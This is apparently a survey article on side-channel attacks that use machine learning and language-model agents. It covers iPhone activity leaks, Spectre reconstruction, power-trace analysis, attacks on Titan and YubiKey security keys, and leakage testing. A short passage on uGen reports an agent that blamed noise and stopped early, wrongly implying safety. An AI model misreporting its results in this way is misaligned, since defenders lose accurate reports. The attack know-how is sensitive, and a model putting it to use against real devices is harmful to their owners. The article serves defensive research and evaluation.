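Gemini suggested 80 channels, and 39 passed. Of the other 41, 30 gave too weak a signal, seven didn't work in the background, three were blocked by the barriers between apps and one was a duplicate. Xu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the accepted channels and report individual results for only six. The best of these, used alone, identified the open app 93.1% of the time.

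The researchers count all 39 channels as new, meaning that no earlier iOS study had reported them as exploitable by an ordinary app. The underlying effects, such as delays when programs share hardware, were already known. The published list includes one channel twice, so at most 38 are distinct.

With GPT-4o in place of Gemini, SCAgent accepted 34 of 60 suggestions, and with Grok 3 it accepted 19 of 50. These figures are unreliable because the accepted and rejected suggestions add up to 70 for GPT-4o and 49 for Grok 3.

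### Activity, not keys

The leaks expose which app is open, which website the user is visiting and what the user does inside some apps. Xu and colleagues did not try to recover a cryptographic key. The table shows how often a classifier identified the correct app out of 100 or the correct website out of 100.

| Channels and classifier | Open app | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier study, with its own classifier | 94.1% | 93.7% |
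| The same channels, with SCAgent's classifier | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| Known and new channels, with SCAgent's classifier | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| New channels only, with SCAgent's classifier | 95.0% | 90.1% |

For apps, nearly all of the improvement over the earlier study came from the classifier, and the new channels added only 0.3 percentage points. They helped more with websites. They matter mainly because they would still work if Apple blocked the channels reported earlier.

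SCAgent also distinguished between six actions in each of three apps, with accuracy above 97% for every app. One of the actions was switching on pregnancy tracking in a health app. There were only about ten test recordings per action, so a single error changes an app's accuracy by more than a percentage point. In every test, the classifier chose from a fixed list. Xu and colleagues report no test with apps, websites or actions outside the lists, so the results don't show how often an attacker would be misled in ordinary use.

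Most of the recordings came from two older iPhones. The researchers had removed the phones' built-in restrictions to automate the measurements, but the attack doesn't require this. A classifier trained on recordings from both phones identified websites about 95% of the time on either one, but this doesn't show how accurate it would be on other iPhone models. On a recent version of iOS, SCAgent identified websites with 96.5% accuracy and apps with 82.0%. The app figure comes from only four training recordings and one test recording per app.

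The language-model fees for the search were low. Finding the private actions in one app took almost an hour and cost $1.98. Proposing and checking ten channels cost $0.22, so the 80 proposed channels cost about $1.76. These fees don't include the researchers' time or the work of making 50 recordings for each app and website.

Xu and colleagues reported the channels to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when they wrote the paper. They also submitted a monitoring app to Apple's App Store to see whether it would pass review, which it did, but they never released it. In their tests of defences, updating the readings less often had little effect. Adding random noise cut the accuracy for websites to about 30%, though it would make the readings less useful to legitimate apps.

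### Prior knowledge instead of a reward

SCAgent does not train any model by reinforcement learning. It prompts Gemini, an existing model whose weights stay fixed, and when a suggestion fails, it includes a summary of the failure in the next prompt. The final classifier is also a pre-trained model, which takes the labeled recordings as examples.

AutoCAT's agent, by contrast, had to learn from rewards and needed millions of simulated steps for some caches. Both in a simulator and on a real Intel processor, it could explore only the cache its designers had connected it to. SCAgent needed only 80 suggestions, which covered parts of a phone as different as its memory and its graphics processor. These counts can't be used to compare the efficiency of the two approaches, because none of these studies gave both kinds of agent the same task, and a step in a simulator takes far fewer resources than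 recordings on a phone. The language model drew on its knowledge to make suggestions, many of which could not work, whereas the trained agent's reward came directly from the outcome of each attempt.

In *uGen*, Roy Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to rebuild known processor attacks so that defenders could test whether a machine is vulnerable. They found that knowledge of published attacks is not enough to make one work. In one experiment, the agents had to write a working version of Spectre for an ARM processor, and a run counted as a success if the program recovered at least half of a secret.

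A single agent with a full set of measuring tools failed in all ten runs. It left out essential steps or put them in the wrong place. When the program leaked nothing, the agent often blamed the machine's protections or noise and stopped too early. A defender who relied on such an agent could mistake a vulnerable machine for a safe one.

The single agent succeeded in five runs out of ten when it could also look up reference documents, which the system had prepared from working versions of the attack. Dividing the work between an agent that wrote the program and another that checked it raised this to seven. With so few runs, that difference may be due to chance, but the effect of the documents is clearer. Because the documents came from working attacks, the experiment measured how well agents can reconstruct a known attack, not whether they can find a new one. The language model dated from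 July 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

*ProcReverser* also tests how to stop agents from drawing the wrong conclusion. Its agents try to determine hidden properties of a processor that affect Spectre attacks, such as how many return addresses it can store, but they recover no secrets. The table shows the share of attempts that gave the right answer on a commercial processor and on simulated ones. The evidence check requires the agents to state in advance which measurements would distinguish the possible explanations, and an ordinary program then verifies that they took those measurements.

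| Set-up | Commercial processor | Simulated processors |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| One agent with evidence check | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Five agents with separate roles | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| Five agents with evidence check | 81.3% | 83.0% |

In one case, the agents had to determine whether a simulated processor was prefetching data. Reading memory in order was faster than reading it in random order, and without the check they took this as proof of prefetching. They repeated the measurement three times but skipped the second measurement in their plan, which would have shown whether the processor had loaded unrequested data. The check caught the omission, and the new measurement showed no prefetching. SCAgent's threshold of twice the guessing rate is a weaker safeguard, because it tests whether a signal is informative but not whether the explanation for it is correct.

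Dividing the work among agents accounted for most of the improvement, but the full system processed almost four times as much text per attempt as the single agent. All the processors used the RISC-V instruction set, so the results may not carry over to Intel or ARM chips.

### Agents that analyse power traces

Language models have also analysed physical measurements, which most work in this field uses. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) identifies Yaman's AgentSCA of 2023 as the first language-model agent for physical side channels. AgentSCA planned measurements from a description of the hardware and refined them using statistical results. In late 2024, Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could read a secret directly from the shape of a power trace. Waligóra, in *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis* (2025), had GPT-4 carry out power and timing attacks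 on real hardware with some human help.

*SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed system, an agent for defensive testing. Given a single instruction in ordinary language, the agent carries out a complete assessment under ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing devices against side-channel attacks. It returns a verdict for each test, with the relevant clause of the standard and the figures behind the verdict.

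The September 2026 revision reports results on 13 sets of real measurements from smart cards, microcontrollers and FPGAs. The agent succeeded in 87.7% to 94.6% of assessments, depending on the language model, and took about four minutes for each. A plain agent without the system's specialised tools and library of 155 documents never succeeded, so, as with uGen, the language model's general knowledge was not enough. A successful assessment shows whether a device passes the standard's tests, which is different from recovering its key.

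*Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that directs measurements of an FPGA running AES. The circuit computes all the AES rounds in one large block of logic, so activity from the other rounds obscures the signal. Ordinary correlation analysis gave a correlation of about 0.11 between predictions and measurements. The agent switched to another method, which gave correlations of more than 0.318 for all 16 bytes of the cipher's internal state. The predictions thus explained about 10% of the variation in the measurements, up from about 1%. Despite the paper's title, the abstract reports neither a recovered key nor an experiment with masking.

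A person working with a language model can also get results quickly from existing traces. The security company eShard describes a session in which the two took an hour to reproduce a published attack on masked AES, on a chip that also shuffled the order of its operations. They then reduced the number of traces that one version of the attack needed from 50,000 to 20,000. The model saved programming and analysis time, but because the method and traces were already public, the session doesn't show that it could plan an attack on an unfamiliar device.

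### Timing leaks in cryptographic code

Some timing leaks can be found in a program's code before anyone measures a device, which lets developers repair them. In September 2025, the maintainers of OpenSSL disclosed such a leak in their code for SM2, a Chinese signature standard, on 64-bit ARM processors. The security company AISLE credits the discovery to its AI system in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, although that system may not work like the agents above. AISLE's *CVE 2025 9231* (2025) lists one of the company's researchers as the reporter and a developer of the repair.

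Unlike the iPhone leaks, this one could expose a private key. But Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9231 openssl* (2025) notes that the reporter measured a timing signal without attempting to recover a key over a network, and that an attack would require very precise timing. OpenSSL also doesn't directly support SM2 certificates for encrypted web connections, so few systems would be exposed.

AI audits of cryptographic code also find errors unrelated to timing. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports seven confirmed bugs in an experimental library from Cloudflare, all since fixed. It highlights two of them, a loss of numerical precision and an access-control failure.

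*Constant-Time Analysis*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, looks specifically for timing leaks. An ordinary program flags operations whose running time can vary with the data, and a coding agent then traces whether that data is secret. The second step is necessary because the program flags a division by a public message length just as it flags one involving a private key. Trail of Bits warns that the main misuse of the tool is treating every flag as a vulnerability.

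Trail of Bits' constant-time analyser has found at least one leak in real code, according to VibeIndex's directory entry *constant-time-analysis*. RustSec, a database of security advisories for the Rust programming language, describes the leak as a division of values derived from the secret key in an implementation of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The analyser is an ordinary program that could have flagged the division without an agent, so the case is weak evidence of what the language model adds.

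The tool examines compiled code without running it, so it can't measure cache timing, the kind of leak AutoCAT's agent searched for. A clean result also applies only to the compiler settings and type of processor tested, because another compiler may turn the same source code into instructions that leak.

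## From laboratory traces to deployed devices

An attacker trains a network on one chip to use it on another. Portability is how well the network works on the second chip. All of ASCAD's traces come from a single chip, so researchers can't use it to measure portability, and the results of the Q-learning agent and AutoPOI on that data don't show how well either would work against a stolen device.

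### A second board

In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) tested the effect on four copies of one circuit board, each with an 8-bit microcontroller that ran AES without countermeasures. They used three random keys and recorded 50,000 power traces for each board-key pair they studied. They chose a chip made with an old manufacturing process, whose copies differ little from one another, so that the results would show the problem in a mild form.

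Three of the classifiers used the 50 samples most strongly correlated with the target value. Two neural networks, a perceptron and a convolutional network, used all 600 samples in the trace. The table shows the attack results when the target differed from the training device in its key, its hardware or both.

| What differed | Classifiers with 50 samples | Networks with all 600 samples |
|---|---|---|
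| Nothing | Key found within 10 traces | Key found after about 3 traces |
| Key | Guessing entropy about 10 or more after 100 traces | About 3 traces |
| Board | Guessing entropy about 10 or more after 100 traces | 7 traces or more |
| Board and key | Guessing entropy about 15 or more after 100 traces | Just over 60 traces |

With a new board and a new key, the best networks needed 60 traces, about 20 times as many as on familiar hardware. That is still very few, so the differences between boards did not protect this chip. But testing on only one device can make an attack look much more effective than it would be on others.

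A new key changes less than a new board does, because the plaintexts are random, so the S-box output takes all 256 values under any key, and the chip handles each value in the same way as before. But with a single training key, each plaintext byte always leads to the same S-box output, so a model can learn to recognise the plaintext instead of the output, and its predictions will then be wrong under another key. This may explain why the classifiers with 50 samples did so badly when only the key changed, although Bhasin and colleagues did not test this.

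A new board changes the signal. Suppose that a byte with four one-bits measures 10.0 units on the training board and a byte with five measures 10.2, while everything on the target measures 0.2 units higher. A byte with four one-bits on the target then looks like one with five. Collecting more traces averages out random noise but doesn't remove this error, which is the same in every trace.

Bhasin and colleagues conclude that changing the board and the key together does far more harm than the sum of the two separate effects. But they tested a change of board alone only between boards 1 and 2, whereas six of the eight pairings behind the last row involve board 4. If board 4 is unusual, it would account for part of the jump from seven traces to 60.

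### Why testing on the same device misleads

Researchers usually guard against overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, by checking the model on traces kept out of training. That works only if those traces resemble the ones the attacker will meet. When Bhasin and colleagues tested a network on fresh traces from the board it was trained on, accuracy kept rising as training went on. Accuracy hardly changed on traces from another board with another key, because what the network was learning was particular to the first board.

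This matters for any agent that designs networks or selects samples, because its reward is a score of this kind. If the traces used to compute the reward come from the training device, the agent is rewarded for networks that work on that device, even if they would fail on another. Neither the Q-learning experiments nor the AutoPOI experiments on ASCAD could have revealed this problem.

Earlier work had found that attacks can perform worse on devices other than the one used for profiling. Bhasin and colleagues cite a template attack on a wireless keyboard that succeeded every time on the profiled keyboard but only 28% of the time on another. In the 2018 CHES CTF contest, the winning attack on protected AES needed one trace from the profiled device, but five traces and 44 hours of further computation on other devices.

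### Training on several devices

Bhasin and colleagues propose mixing traces from at least two devices in both training and validation, so that the network can't rely on the quirks of any one device. In two of the three combinations of boards they tried, the attack on the remaining board then needed about two traces, roughly the same as an attack on a training board. With training on only one board, it had needed more than 20. The third combination improved less. Using one board only for training and another only for validation was less reliable and sometimes made the attack worse.

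Probe position causes the same problem. The researchers took electromagnetic measurements of one board in three sessions, putting the probe back in nearly the same place each time. With 10,000 training traces from one session, all but one of the attacks on another session succeeded within 20 traces, but with 40,000 training traces, most did not. The extra data seems to have made the network more specific to one probe position. Mixing sessions in the training data helped here too.

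Other groups have reached high accuracy across devices in the same way. Das, Golder and colleagues reported more than 99.9% accuracy in *X-DeepSCA* (2019) after training on power traces from several devices. *EM-X-DL* (2020), from an overlapping team, extended the approach to the noisier electromagnetic signal and reported more than 90% accuracy on single traces. Both studies attacked AES on 8-bit microcontrollers, as Bhasin's team did, so the results are weak evidence about modern protected chips. Carbone and colleagues attacked RSA on a security-certified chip. According to Bhasin and colleagues, Carbone's team trained on two devices and tested on a third.

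Several of the strongest recent results don't address portability between devices. For example, the transformer that Gammell and Roy described in August 2026 was trained and tested on the same ASCAD chip. Google's GPAM is better evidence of portability, because its attacks on ECDSA worked on a second chip.

### What a benchmark supplies and an attacker lacks

Researchers who use a public trace collection skip much of an attacker's work, because someone has already obtained the device, connected the equipment and recorded the cipher at the right moment. A real power or electromagnetic attack requires having the device in hand and often opening it. A cache-timing attack requires no physical access, but the attacker's program must run on the same processor as the victim's.

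A profiling attack requires a clone of the target device whose key the attacker knows. Buying a second copy of a product is easy, but many products generate their own keys and never reveal them, so even a legitimate owner can't label the traces.

Traces are also easier to align in the laboratory. Bhasin's boards sent the oscilloscope a signal when encryption began, but a commercial chip usually provides no such signal. The attacker also has to know roughly what the chip is computing. The published ASCAD windows already show where the leakage is, and the source code is available, but makers of secure chips keep their code secret.

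The number of traces an attack needs matters only relative to how long the key lasts. A system that replaces its key after a few hundred messages would defeat an attack that needs a thousand traces. But many keys last much longer. A key that signs a person in to a website, for example, stays valid until its owner revokes it, and the device signs whenever it receives a proper request.

### Two attacks on security keys

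Two detailed tests of what an attack on a real product takes have used hardware security keys, small devices that people plug in or tap when they log in. The device proves its presence by signing a challenge from the website with a private key that should never leave it. It contains a secure element, a chip designed to keep secrets even when an attacker has hold of it.

Lomne and Roche (2021), in *A Side Journey to Titan*, recovered a private key from Google's Titan security key. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, did the same with Yubico's YubiKey 5. Both researchers worked at NinjaLab, a small French security company.

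The Titan project began at the CHES conference in 2018, where Elie Bursztein of Google, later the first author of the GPAM paper, gave a talk promoting side-channel attacks based on machine learning and Google's new security key. Lomne and Roche asked whether his team had tried the attacks on the key. They received a free sample of the key but no clear answer.

| | Titan | YubiKey 5 |
|---|---|---|
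| Time with the device | About 10 hours | A few minutes of measurement, plus opening the case |
| Computation afterwards | About 6 hours | About 24 hours |
| Equipment | About €10,000 | About €10,000, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope |
| Time to develop the attack | More than four months | Two years, with long breaks |
| Role of machine learning | Sorting unlabeled measurements | None in Roche's summary of the attack |

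Roche is confident that the cheaper oscilloscope would have been enough for the YubiKey, and that more engineering could bring the computation below an hour. In both cases, an attacker must usually also steal the victim's password and return the device before the victim notices. The device uses a separate private key for each website, so the attacker has to repeat the measurements for each account. A website can also check the counter that the device increases at every sign-in, which may reveal a copied device after its first use.

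In both attacks, the researchers bought smart cards that had a similar chip and similar or identical cryptographic software, but let the user choose the key. These were not clones in the strict sense, but the researchers used them to work out how the secret program operated, where it leaked, and how to recover a key from the leak. This work took most of the time. Understanding the Titan's program and finding its weakness took months, while Lomne and Roche estimate that repeating the finished attack would take less than a day.

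EUCLEAK, the attack on the YubiKey, also took far less time to repeat than to find. Roche spent two years on the project, but *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment made in its own laboratory. The time Roche spent is therefore a poor measure of the protection that remains once a weakness is public.

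### How the vendors responded

NXP, which made the Titan's secure element, confirmed that all versions of its elliptic-curve software up to 2.9 were vulnerable on two families of chips. Google listed the researchers in its hall of fame but paid no reward, because it considered the flaw to be NXP's. PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys* reports Google's view that the attack did not materially weaken the key's protection against remote attackers. The researchers likewise say that using a vulnerable key is still much safer than using none, since a key's main purpose is to stop phishing.

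Infineon, which made the YubiKey's chip, received the EUCLEAK findings in April 2024 and had a working repair by July. The company had been masking the sensitive number with a random value, and the repair makes that value longer. Roche suspects that every Infineon security chip running the company's own cryptographic software has the flaw, and Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. He demonstrated the complete attack on two products and found signs of the same leak in two others.

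Yubico had already been replacing Infineon's software with its own, and released the new version in May 2024. Owners can't update the software on a YubiKey, so older keys remain vulnerable. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the problem as moderate, 4.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, because an attacker needs the device, special equipment and knowledge of the accounts. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) gives the same score for Swissbit keys.

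### What learning contributed

Like the chips that GPAM attacked, the Titan signs with ECDSA, and its electromagnetic signal leaked information about the bits of each signature's secret number. Lomne and Roche used learning for only one step, in which a standard clustering algorithm sorted short stretches of the signal into two groups, one for each value of a bit. They then calculated the private key from these partly known numbers. The attack used 6,000 signatures, of which the researchers kept 156 for the final calculation. Seven of those contained errors, but the calculation succeeded after a few dozen attempts on different selections.

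Clustering requires no labels, so the researchers could apply it directly to the Titan's own traces. They largely avoided the portability problem because they carried over a method from the smart card rather than a trained model. The attack is also relevant to SCARL, whose designers did not compare their agent with an ordinary clustering algorithm. Such an algorithm was enough against the Titan, a commercial product, although the cipher and the leak differed from SCARL's.

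EUCLEAK began when Roche noticed that the duration of one step of the signature varied from run to run, which is unusual for such a sensitive operation. Exploiting this variation required a long study of how Infineon had programmed that step.

Nobody appears to have published an attack that uses reinforcement learning to recover a key from a commercial product. AutoCAT and μRL come closest, because their agents found leaks on real Intel processors, but neither recovered a key. With supervised learning, Carbone's team attacked a certified chip, and Carré's team recovered a key from an old version of OpenSSL.

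The attacks on the two security keys suggest a reason for this. The reinforcement learning agents for power traces design networks, choose samples or sort measurements after someone has found and recorded the leaking operation. On the Titan and the YubiKey, finding and understanding that operation was most of the work. AutoCAT and μRL do search for the leak itself, but only because a program can run millions of experiments on a processor and get each result immediately.

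### A network that was right for the wrong reason

A successful learned attack proves that the measurements contain information about the secret, but not where that information comes from. Cook, Drean and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead in *There's Always a Bigger Fish* (ISCA, a computer architecture conference, 2022).

They re-examined a well-known attack that identifies which website a person is loading in another browser tab. The attacking page repeatedly reads through enough memory to fill the processor's cache and records how quickly it does so. A neural network identifies the website from that record. Because the attack was built around the cache, researchers had assumed that the leak came from the cache.

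Cook and colleagues removed the memory accesses and had the attacking page count as fast as it could. The classifier still recognised the websites at least as well as before. The researchers traced most of the leakage to interrupts, which occur when the operating system pauses a program to handle something else, such as data arriving from the network. Loading a website causes a characteristic pattern of interrupts, each of which briefly stops the count, so redesigning the cache would not have prevented the attack.

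The attack reveals browsing habits rather than keys, but the lesson applies to any learned attack whose designers draw conclusions from how they took the measurements. Xu and colleagues avoid the question of physical cause by defining their iPhone channels by what an app can measure. That is enough to show that a phone leaks, but Apple's engineers would still have to find the cause to remove it.

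### How evaluators use learning

Evaluation laboratories now routinely use deep learning, and Karayalçin and colleagues describe its place in evaluation procedures as standardised. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which certifies secure chips, issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Machine-Learning based Side-Channel Attack Resistance* in 2024. The manufacturer can supply an evaluator with source code, samples with known keys and sometimes the random masks, so many benchmark assumptions that are unrealistic for an attacker hold in the laboratory.

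Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying secure products, takes account of the difference by having evaluators award points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment needed to develop an attack and then to repeat it. Lomne and Roche scored their own attack at 27 points, 16 for development and 11 for repetition. By that score, the Titan's chip resists attackers of moderate ability but not the strongest. Learning could lower such scores by reducing the time or expertise needed, even if the number of traces stayed the same.

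Certification evaluations can still miss serious flaws. The chips and software affected by EUCLEAK passed about 80 evaluations over 14 years, at the two highest levels of attack testing. Roche found the leak without the source code that the evaluators had. A learned attack could have caught it only if someone had aimed one at the signature step that leaked.

Experts can overlook leaks even in a program they know well. Gammell and colleagues give the example of ASCAD, whose creators explained the leakage through two pairs of internal values. Other researchers later found more values that contributed. Gammell's team therefore recommends using learned methods alongside expert analysis, because a network can detect a leak that nobody thought to look for.

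Before attempting an attack, a laboratory often tests whether a device leaks at all. This is the purpose of ISO/IEC 17825, the standard that Zhou and Wang's language-model agent applies. In the usual form of the test, the device encrypts one fixed input many times, mixed with random inputs, and the evaluator compares the two sets of traces at every moment. For averages m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ traces,

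t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. Chance alone produces one at about seven moments in a million.

In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) applied TVLA to an AES-256 circuit on an Artix-7, the type of chip used in the SCARL attack on Ascon. The circuit leaked and failed the standard. With 20,000 traces for each configuration, 84 samples exceeded the limit in the power measurements and 10 in the electromagnetic ones. A recording would need more than ten million samples for 84 to exceed the limit by chance.

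The abstract reports no recovered key, and the test doesn't measure how many traces an attacker would need to recover one. Some of the difference between fixed and random inputs may come from the chip handling the input itself, which is not secret. The counts also don't show that the power signal is eight times as dangerous, because one leaking operation can affect many neighbouring moments.

A pass would be just as limited. If both sets of traces have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by 0.07, t is about 2.5 with 2,500 traces in each set and about 4.9 with 10,000, so the same device passes with the smaller sets and fails with the larger ones. The test also checks each moment separately, so a perfectly masked chip could pass even though a neural network could recover its key.
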